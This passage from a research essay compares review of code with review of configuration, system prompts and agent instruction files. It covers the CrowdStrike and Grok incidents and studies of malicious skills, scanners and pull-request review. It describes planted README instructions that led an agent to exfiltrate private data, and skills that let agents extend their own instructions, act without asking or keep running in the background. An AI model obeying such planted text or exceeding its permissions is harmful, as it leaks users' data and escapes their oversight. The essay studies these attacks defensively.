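Looking like a document played little part, at least for customers, because they received the completed forms in a binary file that did not look like one. CrowdStrike's case is therefore evidence about the name an organization gives a change, which may matter even when no one looks at the file.

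### A form with 21 fields and a sensor with 20 values

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no trouble at first because the last field in the tests and the first four forms sent to customers contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the interpreter did not need the missing value.

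At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike sent two more forms, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. The validator passed that form because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list into memory it could not use. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer, not just one program.

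CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices by then, less than 1% of the total. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled operations, and some emergency call centers stopped working. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. Recovery was slow at first because someone had to restart each computer and delete the file by hand.

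The underlying mistakes were all in software. The sensor supplied too few values, the interpreter did not check whether it had reached the end of the list, and the validator relied on a false assumption. Treating something as code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. The sensor had been through CrowdStrike's full tests and staged release, yet the fault went unnoticed for nearly five months.

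But the "content" label did determine how many customers the fault reached. If CrowdStrike had first sent the forms to its own Windows computers, as it did with new sensors, some of those computers would very probably have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release.

### Did content get lighter checks because it had to ship fast?

Security companies have good reason to hurry, since customers remain exposed to a new attack until the update arrives. The written *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) explains that CrowdStrike updates code less often but sends new configurations rapidly to keep up with threats. Meyers also told the committee that "speed does matter". Perhaps the company checked content lightly because it had no time for more, and would have done so even if it had considered the updates dangerous.

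CrowdStrike's response is the best test of this explanation. The company now tests every new form in the interpreter before release. Updates go to its own computers first, then to early adopters, and then to other customers, who can delay or refuse them. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of values and made the interpreter check the length of the list. Two months after the outage, IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that the company was reviewing content more intensively but still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day.

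CrowdStrike could therefore have kept its old pace with much stronger checks. Such checks do delay each update, which the number released per day doesn't show, and Meyers acknowledged that customers who wait go without the latest threat information. But a trial on a few of the company's own machines would have taken little time, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity. The July 19 update was also meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

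A general culture of haste would not explain the difference in how CrowdStrike checked code and content either. Nearly two dozen former employees told the news site Semafor that the company put speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied that poor quality control caused the outage. Even if the former employees were right, such haste should have weakened the checks on code too.

A long run of success probably mattered more. CrowdStrike lists its trust in the validator and the good performance of the earlier forms among its reasons for releasing the July update. If it sent out 10 to 12 updates a day for a decade, it sent about 40,000, and Meyers knew of no previous failure like this one. Trusting updates because of that record resembles habituation, but the record was also evidence that a typical update was safe. No one could tell from it how much damage one bad update would do if every customer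 received it at once.

The need for speed can explain why CrowdStrike wanted a lighter process for content than for code, but not why it skipped even a quick trial. Skipping the trial makes more sense if people believed that configuration data could not crash a computer. Meyers's testimony supports this explanation, though he was accounting for the decision after the fact on behalf of a company facing large claims for damages.

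CrowdStrike also reclassified the files without changing what they were. Meyers told the committee that the company was now "treating the content updates as code", and added that he didn't believe this was an industry standard. The updates were still forms that analysts filled in. The new label may have been just a convenient name for the new checks and not the reason for them, but either way CrowdStrike had chosen the old checks, and nothing about the files required them.

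### Staged release of configuration

Staged release can limit the damage from a fault that nobody foresaw. Suppose an update crashes every computer that receives it. If the company sends it to 1% of the machines first and watches them, an outage that would have hit 8.5 million computers stops at 85,000. This works best for faults that are quick to appear and obvious. A fault that makes results slightly worse could pass through every stage unnoticed.

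Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, also released software more cautiously than configuration changes. It suffered global outages on November 18 and December 5, 2025. Plushcap's *Code Orange*, a summary of Cloudflare's recovery plan, attributes both to rapid, uncontrolled configuration changes. Cloudflare decided to roll out these changes gradually, as it already did with software.

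The work took more than six months. sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the main result, an internal system called Snapstone that by default ties the release of a configuration change to measurements of the network's health. Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages. On January 22, 2026, before the work was finished, another configuration error reached Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare reported that an automated change to routing policy made a router in Miami mistakenly announce routes to other networks.

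Cloudflare's outages came sixteen months after CrowdStrike's, and CrowdStrike had an earlier example to learn from. Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that Symantec, another security company, crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates in stages. Companies seem to learn separately, and usually after a failure, that configuration can do as much damage as code.

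### How a change to Grok's prompt got past review

Grok's behavior depends partly on its system prompt, the standing instructions a company writes for a model. Unlike CrowdStrike's forms, a system prompt is ordinary prose that anyone can read. But because a language model carries it out, its effects are harder to predict.

On May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* cites examples such as questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming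 service.

xAI already required review of such changes. It said that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes", so on paper it already treated the prompt as code. This did not help, because at least one person could put a new prompt into use without the review. xAI promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that until then the review had been a rule for staff to follow, with no reliable technical barrier behind it.

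A similar change in February had made Grok briefly ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. In a post quoted by Willison, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. The employee apparently thought one person could decide to edit the prompt.

xAI did not say who made the May change, publish its wording or explain how the person avoided review. Many people blamed a "rogue employee", and Grok itself used the phrase in a reply to a user. But Grok's reply is not evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible story about its own prompt without any knowledge of who edited it.

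The company also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. xAI maintains a public collection of prompts there, but two months after the promise, the collection turned out to be missing some of the instructions that Grok received.

### Old instructions return in July

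On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and began calling itself "MechaHitler", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI had blamed a direct edit to the prompt in May, but this time it said an update to the surrounding program had added outdated instructions to the prompt. Those instructions stayed in use for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

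To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post and to reply "just like a human" while keeping the conversation engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok match whatever users had written, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

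The second and third lines sound like harmless advice on style. A reviewer could have read both closely and approved them, because the danger appeared only when the model applied them to hateful posts. Testing the model on such posts would have been much more likely to reveal the problem. xAI said that it normally tests Grok's behavior before releasing changes, but did not say whether it had tested this update.

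The label may have misled people in the opposite direction here. Anyone who reviewed the update would have seen a change to a program, and may not have realized that it would also change the prompt. A rule that applies only to edits of the prompt file would not have covered this update.

Publishing the prompts didn't expose the problem either. Willison noticed that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts, and he called the company's manual way of updating them inadequate. According to Newsday, another outdated line, which told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", had been on GitHub in May. But someone who read the public prompt in July could not have known which old instructions the program was adding to it.

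#### Two explanations for the July posts

Others connected the posts to a deliberate edit. The Verge, cited by PolitiFact, reported that over the July 4 weekend xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR reported that xAI removed the instruction on July 8. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

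xAI's list of responsible lines does not include that instruction. The company could run experiments that outsiders could not, so its account deserves some weight. But it also had a reason to prefer an accident with old code over a decision it had made a few days earlier. Both sets of instructions were in use during those hours, and they may well have reinforced each other.

The need for speed explains little about Grok, because no attacker was forcing xAI to publish a new prompt that night. A New York Times analysis, summarized by The Decoder, found that xAI used short prompt edits to shift Grok's political answers quickly and cheaply. Prompt edits can go out fast because they are easy to make, which may tempt people to skip review, but CrowdStrike had a different reason for moving fast.

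### A prompt change that passed its tests in 2026

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make its model Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the change for weeks without finding a problem, according to InfoQ (2026). Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and the company removed the line on April 20.

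Anthropic had tested the prose, so it is hard to blame this on a belief that prose is harmless. The tests were too narrow, much like CrowdStrike's, which used a wildcard in the last field. Anthropic also says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might not have been enough.

The fault was also much harder to notice than a crash, so a staged release monitored only for crashes would not have caught the new line. Two other changes had been making Claude Code worse at different times for different users, and Anthropic at first struggled to tell their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. According to The Decoder, Anthropic now requires every change to the system prompt to pass a broad set of tests designed for the particular model.

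## Agent skills and READMEs: what individual readers notice

CrowdStrike, xAI and Anthropic all had staff who could have tested a change more broadly before releasing it, but someone who downloads an open-source project or installs a skill usually decides alone whether to trust it. They can read the files, rely on whoever published them, or run a scanner that checks them for signs of danger. Two small studies from 2026 examined what people notice when the danger is in written text rather than program code.

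### Fifteen readers and a planted instruction

Programmers write a README for other people, but a coding agent reads it too when a user asks it to install the project. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, added harmful instructions to 500 READMEs from real projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, followed them in up to 85% of trials and sent private data to a server the researchers controlled. Newer models may well resist more often, but the result shows that a README can shape an agent's behavior.

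The researchers then gave some of these READMEs to 15 people from a European university. The participants were aged 23 to 30, had backgrounds in fields such as computer science and electrical engineering, and had all used READMEs before. Each reviewed three, for a total of 45 reviews. Their task was to find sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing to make the README clearer or more complete.

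Nobody identified a planted instruction. In 24 of the reviews, participants reported nothing abnormal. In 18, they criticized only grammar or unnatural wording. In the other three, they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous.

Eighteen reviews were about wording, a category Kao and colleagues intended for planted sentences that a reader called unclear or unnatural. Some participants may therefore have read a harmful instruction and suggested better grammar without recognizing the danger. But one of the published examples complains about a long introductory paragraph, so not every comment in the category was about the planted text.

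The participants edited, as Kao and colleagues had asked them to, so the results don't show that people can't detect such instructions. The researchers chose this task because a security warning would have made people unusually alert. The task is a fair imitation of tidying up documentation, but a person about to let an agent follow a README has a different question in mind. The researchers list a security-focused review as a next step.

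The researchers also asked several language models whether each README was safe. The two best, GPT-4o and o3, flagged 90% of the READMEs that contained a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones. Other models did worse, and one flagged none of the planted instructions. Models aren't people, but most of the instructions were evidently recognizable to a reader who was looking for danger, which suggests that it matters what question a reader is asked.

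The study also had no group that read the same content as code. People reviewing a program for clarity might miss a harmful line just as often, because they would also be thinking about names and layout. So we can't conclude from the zero that the look of a document made anyone less careful.

Fifteen people is also a small sample. If 18% of similar readers would notice such an instruction, a group of fifteen would include none of them about one time in twenty. The researchers had checked that the planted text suited each README, so clumsier instructions might have stood out more.

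### Students who checked the script

The students Wen and colleagues taught at the University of Washington in spring 2026 did have security in mind. They were taking cybersecurity courses, and their exercise was to approve, require changes to, or reject each of three skills. One skill saved assignment reminders, one reduced the number of confirmations during routine maintenance, and one kept checking a to-do list after a work session ended.

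Each skill came with a short script that did nothing harmful, so someone who read only the script would find nothing wrong. The risk was in the written instructions and settings, which allowed the agent to add to its own future instructions, act without asking, or keep running after the student had stopped working.

According to Wen and colleagues, the students already knew how to review code, and when they found no problem in the script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. This comes closer to the claim about appearance than the README study does, because the students had a program and a page of instructions in the same package and apparently based their judgment of its safety on the program.

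However, the instructors observed this in class and didn't measure it. They don't report how many students made the mistake or how often. All three skills had a harmless script, so the instructors couldn't compare them with a skill that had a risky script and harmless instructions. The students might have missed dangers in code as well.

The survey was small, with 11 of the 22 students volunteering to answer questions before and after the activity. Beforehand, the researchers asked them what they would check before approving a new tool, script, extension or skill. Seven said they would rely on other people's judgment, such as by checking where the software came from or whether others had reviewed it. Five would check whether it requested more access than it needed. Only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions.

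One in 11 is a very uncertain estimate, because even if the volunteers were typical, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%. The question also covered ordinary tools and scripts, which may not contain instructions for an agent. The students had not yet studied agents or skills in their courses, so some may not have known that an agent follows SKILL.md.

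That ignorance could come from the file's appearance. Someone who takes SKILL.md for a user manual has little reason to search it for danger, much like someone who takes terms of service for a routine notice. But the survey included no question about what students thought the file was.

After the activity, six of the 11 students wrote about checking how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. Their average confidence that they could decide what should happen before someone installs a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5. The students answered just after a lesson on this point, so the results don't show what they would do months later, but they suggest that much of the problem was not knowing where to look, which a teacher can fix fairly quickly.

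Knowing where to look wasn't always enough. One student wrote that they hadn't connected a setting in the to-do skill with the agent running in the background until the scanner pointed it out. Ten of the 11 said the scanner added something to their own inspection.

### What installing a skill authorizes

Reading a script is a reasonable way to judge what it will do, but reading a skill is less reliable because its instructions cover actions the agent has not yet chosen, on files that may not yet exist.

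The maintenance skill from the classroom instructed the agent to treat related follow-up actions as approved and to ask only if an action was obviously unrelated. Suppose a student installs it and asks the agent to tidy the formatting of an essay. The agent reformats three files, and the student is happy. A month later, in another folder, the student asks for a light cleanup. The agent treats deleting old drafts as part of the job and deletes them without asking. The student's single decision to install the skill covered both actions, although they could not have foreseen the deletion. Wen and colleagues suggest changing the skill to list every action the agent may take without permission.

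The skill in this example doesn't give the agent any new powers, since the agent could already delete files. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a skill as giving it the standing to direct an agent that already has the user's access.

Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces to see how much of that access the skills could use. Half contained evidence that they could run shell commands. About a third could read files, slightly fewer could change files or use the network, and 13% could reach credentials such as passwords. But 3,128 of the skills, mostly style guides and other reference material, scored zero on the researchers' exposure scale, so installing one of them is probably not much riskier than saving a web page.

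Another 1,306 skills had high or critical exposure but were not judged malicious. A skill that manages someone's cloud servers has to be powerful to be useful. Even if its author is honest, a user still has to decide whether to let an agent use it unsupervised, and skill descriptions often leave out the information needed to make that decision.

Of the 2,871 skills that relied on outside software, 2,830 did not specify an exact version for at least one component. The code those skills run can therefore change even after someone has carefully read and approved them.

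### How common harmful skills are

Estimates of how many public skills are harmful range from about one in 600 to nearly half, mainly because researchers count different things.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the strictest large count in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious in an isolated environment. Two researchers then reviewed the ones that had done something alarming and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills collected. The marketplaces removed all 157.

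The confirmed share of malicious skills is a lower bound, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds. In a sample of the suspicious skills that the researchers had not confirmed as malicious, 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in that time. Nobody knows how many of those skills would have done harm. If all of them had, the share of malicious skills would be about 4%.

The newest estimate that tries to separate malice from mere risk comes from Pandey and colleagues. In July and August 2026, they scanned 6,309 skills, leaving out the most popular and the least used. They classed 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious, together 5.4%. A language model assigned these labels, and the cases are not confirmed. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which professional testers also use. The researchers read in full 140 of the skills labeled benign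 and found no missed threats, so the model probably didn't overlook many.

Scanner warnings are far more common than either figure. In November 2026, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reported that one scanner used by the marketplace ClawHub advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills it had analyzed. *Context Matters* (2026) found that at least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh. Scanners also disagree about which skills are dangerous. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, and all three flagged only 0.69% of them.

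Probably between a fraction of a percent and about 5% of skills are harmful. That share could change quickly because a few attackers publish many of the harmful skills. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the cases Liu and colleagues confirmed. The number of harmful skills is also a poor guide to how many people install them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads, though a download doesn't necessarily mean someone was harmed.

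Harmful instructions can also reach an agent outside any marketplace. On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file the company had found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. A coding agent working in the folder followed it and tried to install known malware, but the company, which sells protection against such attacks, stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody at the customer knew how the file had got there, so this was not a case of someone reading it and trusting its appearance.

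### How scanners do on code and on prose

If people overlook harmful prose mainly because it looks innocent, a program that reads everything might do better. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of program in *MalSkillBench*, using 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated most of the malicious ones themselves and kept only those that showed their intended behavior when an agent ran them. Some of the malicious skills did harm through program code, and others through written instructions to the agent.

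| Scanner | Harmful code caught | Harmful prose caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |

All four scanners that Guo and colleagues tested did worse on harmful prose than on harmful code, but Sentry's scanner caught almost as much of the prose as the code. The large drops were in the other three. These detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on harmful prose.

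Sentry had a high detection rate, but it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills. If 54 of every 1,000 skills were harmful, in line with the estimate from Pandey and colleagues, the scanner would catch about 53 of them and also flag about 222 harmless ones, so only one warning in five would be correct. If only 0.16% of skills were harmful, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be correct. People who saw that many false alarms would soon have good reason to take the warnings less seriously, as they did with browser warnings about badly configured sites.

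(The harmless skills in the test were among ClawHub's most downloaded. Pandey and colleagues found that popular skills tend to have more exposure, so the false alarm rate might be lower for skills in general.)

### Habit or a harder problem?

A page's appearance doesn't affect scanners, so their misses must have another cause. Their developers may be in the habit of looking for threats in code, because the security industry has spent decades collecting signs of malicious code. A scanner with fixed rules finds only what its developers thought to list, which could explain why Cisco's rules caught so little harmful prose. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found much the same with its own static analysis, which inspects files without running them. Attacks in code produced several signals, while attacks that depended on meaning produced weak ones or none.

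But two of the scanners that use a language model to read the whole skill did clearly worse on prose too, so missing rules can't fully explain the difference. Guo and colleagues argue that whether a written instruction is harmful often depends on what the skill is supposed to do. An instruction to upload a folder is normal in a backup skill and alarming in a calculator. Code has this problem too, but a reader can usually tell from the code which folder will be sent and where. With prose, the agent may not decide those details until it acts.

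Evidence from running skills supports the view that prose is harder to judge. In November 2026, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. Cisco's scanner in its default form caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. The researchers then built their own system and tested it with different kinds of evidence, using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. A language model that only read the skills scored 0.70. Adding a record of what happened in a restricted trial run raised the score to 0.85. Adding findings from static rules raised it to 0.89, and the system then caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills with five false alarms.

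The trial run made the largest difference, even though the model had already read the text. Reading a skill attentively may not be enough for a person either, and watching the agent use it on unimportant files first could help. A short trial still wouldn't prove the skill safe, since it covers only a few of the things an agent might do.

Readers also have some reason to pay more attention to code. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills, 94.5% of those with harmful code showed the intended behavior, compared with 75.8% of those with harmful prose. A written attack works only if the model follows the instructions. Written attacks were also rare among the 703 malicious skills that the researchers collected from the wild.

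However, a reader who checks only the script and skips SKILL.md as documentation can miss most of the danger. In the malicious skills they confirmed, Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the flaws in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in separate code files. Only about a third of all the flaws were attempts to manipulate the agent through its instructions, so SKILL.md evidently contained plenty of technical content too, including much that a programmer might have recognized in a script.

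The difficulty of judging instructions can explain why a careful reader gets one wrong, but not why the students in Washington thought a clean script was enough to show that a skill was safe. Habit or ignorance of what a skill is seems a more likely cause. To separate these causes, researchers could put the same harmful effect in the script for half the participants and in the instructions for the other half, then tell everyone to judge both files. If participants who read both files still missed the harm more often in the instructions, prose would be harder to judge. If they missed it equally often in both, the main problem would be where people choose to look. The students' recommendations for each skill, written before and after they used the scanner, might have given a first indication, but Wen and colleagues didn't collect the worksheets as research data.

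## Agent instruction files in pull requests: what reviewers comment on

When a team shares its agent's instructions in a project, a second person can often object to a change before it takes effect. Yang and colleagues studied reviewers' comments on 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 open-source projects. Most of the changes drew no substantive comment. To know whether the files' resemblance to documents contributed to this, we also need to know how often changes to ordinary code draw no substantive comment.

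### How the researchers chose and coded the pull requests

Yang and colleagues searched an April 2026 snapshot of World of Code, an archive of open-source development, for changes to files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. They kept only pull requests from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars that had at least one comment from a person or bot other than the author. The comment requirement excludes changes that nobody else commented on, so instruction files in general probably get even less review than the sample suggests.

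At least 963 of the pull requests, about a third, showed explicit signs that AI had written or helped write them. In 72.4% of cases the instruction file was new, so the reviewer had no earlier version to compare it with.

The researchers first decided which comments addressed an instruction file. They automatically counted any comment attached to a line of the file, but they automatically counted a bare approval only if the pull request changed only instruction files. A reviewer who read every file in a mixed pull request and simply approved it could therefore appear to have ignored the instructions. Fixed rules classified 91.8% of the 23,651 comments, and people coded the rest by hand with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.630). Coders then marked which of the relevant comments raised a real concern.

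### Where review stopped

Of the 2,870 pull requests, 2,078 (72.4%) had no substantive review of the instruction file. In 721 of them, there was no effective review at all after the researchers discarded messages from bots that skipped the review or failed. Another 949 had comments, but none on the instruction file. The other 1,200 pull requests had at least one comment on the file, and in 792 of these a person or an AI tool raised a substantive concern.

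| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Any comment on the instruction file | A substantive comment on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 882 | 411 (47%) | 242 (27%) |
| AI only | 484 | 337 (70%) | 194 (40%) |
| People and AI | 530 | 446 (84%) | 353 (67%) |
| Other automated tools only | 257 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Nobody | 717 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's two counts of unreviewed pull requests, 717 and 721, differ slightly.)

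About 250 of the 949 pull requests had comments only from automated tools that don't use AI, so they aren't evidence that a person skipped the instructions. The more informative people-only row covers 882 pull requests, and in 471 of them human reviewers commented on something but not on the instruction file.

AI reviewers commented on the file more often than human reviewers did, but 39.5% of their comments were summaries with no judgment. Among human comments, 18.9% were bare approvals. Pull requests with both kinds of reviewer did best, though this may be because important changes attract more reviewers of both kinds.

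### Would code have drawn more comments?

The census has no comparison group of code files, and 69% of the pull requests also changed other kinds of files, with a median of four. If comments landed at random on one instruction file and four other files, a single comment would miss the instruction file 80% of the time, and three would all miss it 51% of the time. That is close to the 53% of people-only pull requests in which nobody commented on the instruction file. The census averaged about eight comments per pull request, which would make a miss much less likely, but that average includes comments from AI and other tools, and real comments tend to cluster.

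*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest comparable rate for code. It covers six large projects and also leaves out pull requests without reviewer comments. When a pull request changed both the program and its tests, reviewers commented on only 35.9% of the program files and 26.7% of the test files.

Instruction files seem to draw comments more often than that, at 47%, but the units differ. Yang and colleagues count a pull request if any of its instruction files drew a comment, and there were about 1.9 such files per pull request. If each file had an independent 35.9% chance of a comment, about 57% of pull requests would have at least one. On that basis, instruction files draw comments slightly less often than code. The comparison is too rough to settle which draws more, but it doesn't show a large gap.

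Test files look as much like code as program files do, yet they drew fewer comments when both changed together. When each changed alone, test files drew almost as many (38.1% and 39.3%). Reviewers apparently read the main program first and have less attention left for the files changed with it. The same thing probably happened in the instruction-file census, where most mixed pull requests included code.

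Reviewers rarely comment on build specifications, the files that tell a computer how to assemble a program from its parts, even when they have nothing else to review. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) examined 502,931 sets of changes in two large software communities, Qt and Eclipse, and found comments in 5.87% of reviews of build specifications alone, compared with 16.61% for program code. Eight of the nine developers interviewed for the study mentioned that colleagues had little interest in build tools or knowledge of them. Reviewers may pass over AGENTS.md for the same reason, since few people have much experience of what makes a good one.

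In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) found that only 26,685 of 219,476 pull requests in 138 popular Java projects, about 12%, had received a review comment from a person. This figure can't be compared directly with the 27.6% of instruction-file pull requests that had a substantive comment, because the instruction-file sample excluded pull requests with no comments.

#### The effect of a file's position

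GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and Fregnan and colleagues found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after they accounted for the size of the change and other differences. The correlation was modest (−0.203). *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found a weaker correlation (−0.121) in another set of reviews.

A correlation could arise because important files happen to come early in the alphabet, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review a change to five files, without telling them that the first and last each contained a planted fault. About half saw the two faulty files in the opposite order. One fault was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 people found it, compared with 18 of 50 when it was in the last.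 For the other fault, a missing command in a list of cases, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and could easily be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three-quarters thought position had made no difference to whether they found the faulty condition.

A file's position can therefore change the detection rate even when the file looks the same. But position probably doesn't explain why reviewers neglect instruction files. In an alphabetical list, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md come before common folder names such as `lib` and `src`, so they will often be near the top, where files tend to get more comments.

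A better test would use only the 1,979 mixed pull requests. It would compare each instruction file with a code file of similar length and position in the same pull request, counting the substantive comments on both. If reviewers still commented less on the instruction files, competition from other files could no longer explain the difference. Reviewers' unfamiliarity with instruction files still could, so it would be useful to include a build specification as a third file.

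### What reviewers object to

Yang and colleagues sorted the substantive comments into 16 kinds of concern. This table shows seven, with each one's share of all relevant comments from people or AI reviewers.

| Concern | Example of an objection | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | The file should list what a test needs before it can run | 24.6% | 5.4% |
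| A stated fact is wrong | A command does more than the file describes | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The text has no value | It only lists the software the project depends on | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule shouldn't exist | AI perhaps shouldn't use this programming feature at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The text is out of date | A change of tools has already solved the problem | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| The text is made up | The project has no folder with that name | 1.5% | 0.3% |
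| Spelling or layout is wrong | "multpile" should be "multiple" | 2.8% | 19.0% |

People rarely commented on spelling and layout. About a quarter of their comments were about missing content, which is hard to notice because there is no bad line to point to. A few comments were about security. One reviewer objected that permission to run any `cat` command, which displays file contents, could let Claude read a file of secrets and send it to the model.

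Missing and unwarranted rules show most clearly why it is so hard to build an oracle for these files. A test can't run an instruction that nobody wrote. The agent may follow an unwarranted rule and the project's tests may all pass, even though the maintainers would have preferred no rule. A rule can also be correct when it is reviewed and go out of date a year later, when nobody is reviewing it.

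Someone can, however, catch a false statement about what a command does by running the command. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a way to derive automated checks from instruction files. Such a check can catch an agent breaking a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule was a good idea.

Code reviewers also spend much of their time on issues that tests can't check. Earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite found that about 75% of code review comments concern maintainability, including naming, structure and readability.

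Even after a project adds an instruction file, it can be hard to tell whether the file was worth adding. *Toward Instructions-as-Code* (Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) compared 15,549 pull requests written by coding agents in 148 projects, before and after each project created its first instruction file. The share of pull requests accepted rose by at least 20% relative to its earlier level in 41 projects and fell by at least 20% in 39. Some projects had only five pull requests before and five after, so chance could explain many of these changes. Projects that improved had longer files, with a median of 976 words against 569, but that may be because better-run projects write more.

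Arabat and Sayagh studied the agents' later work, not how people reviewed the instruction files, so their results can't confirm or contradict the census. The results do suggest that it is reasonable for a reviewer to ask whether a file should exist, and that the project may not be able to answer from its own records.

### How many human concerns AI reviewers recovered

AI reviewers might make fewer of these comments because nobody has told them to review thoroughly. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave three AI reviewers the same pull requests that people had reviewed. Coders had checked the concerns people raised against the project, the discussion and the web, and dropped 25 that were wrong. The test used 1,912 of the remaining concerns, from 446 pull requests. Each AI reviewer could see the whole project and the author's description, but couldn't search the web.

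| AI reviewer | Model | Human concerns recovered, out of 1,912 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |

Two people judged whether each review had recovered a concern. To count a match, a judge had to quote a continuous passage from the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The AI could use other words or propose another solution, but a neutral mention or praise of the disputed text didn't count. A second, stricter round of judging lowered the scores only slightly. Together, the three AI reviewers recovered 132 concerns, or 6.9%.

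Under the rule, a valid concern doesn't count unless a human also raised it. This matters most for missing content, which accounts for 648 of the 1,912 concerns. If an instruction file lacks ten useful things, two competent reviewers could each name three and agree on none. No second group of people reviewed the same files, so nobody knows what share of the concerns another person would also have raised. It would very likely be more than 4%, but perhaps far less than 100%.

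Where the outcome was known, pull request authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught, so the missed concerns weren't mostly trivial. The researchers had counted authors' actions as one sign that a concern was valid, which raises both figures but doesn't explain the difference between them.

Some of the reviews also contained mistakes. OpenCode praised a file for its correct folder structure, although the human reviewer had pointed out that one of the folders didn't exist. In another case, Codex and Claude Code both suggested that a file should name Java 25 as the latest long-term support version, although the human reviewer had confirmed it was Java 21. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the models were probably applying newer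 facts to an old change. The human reviewer was right at the time, though the file is now out of date.

#### Comparing the scores with code review

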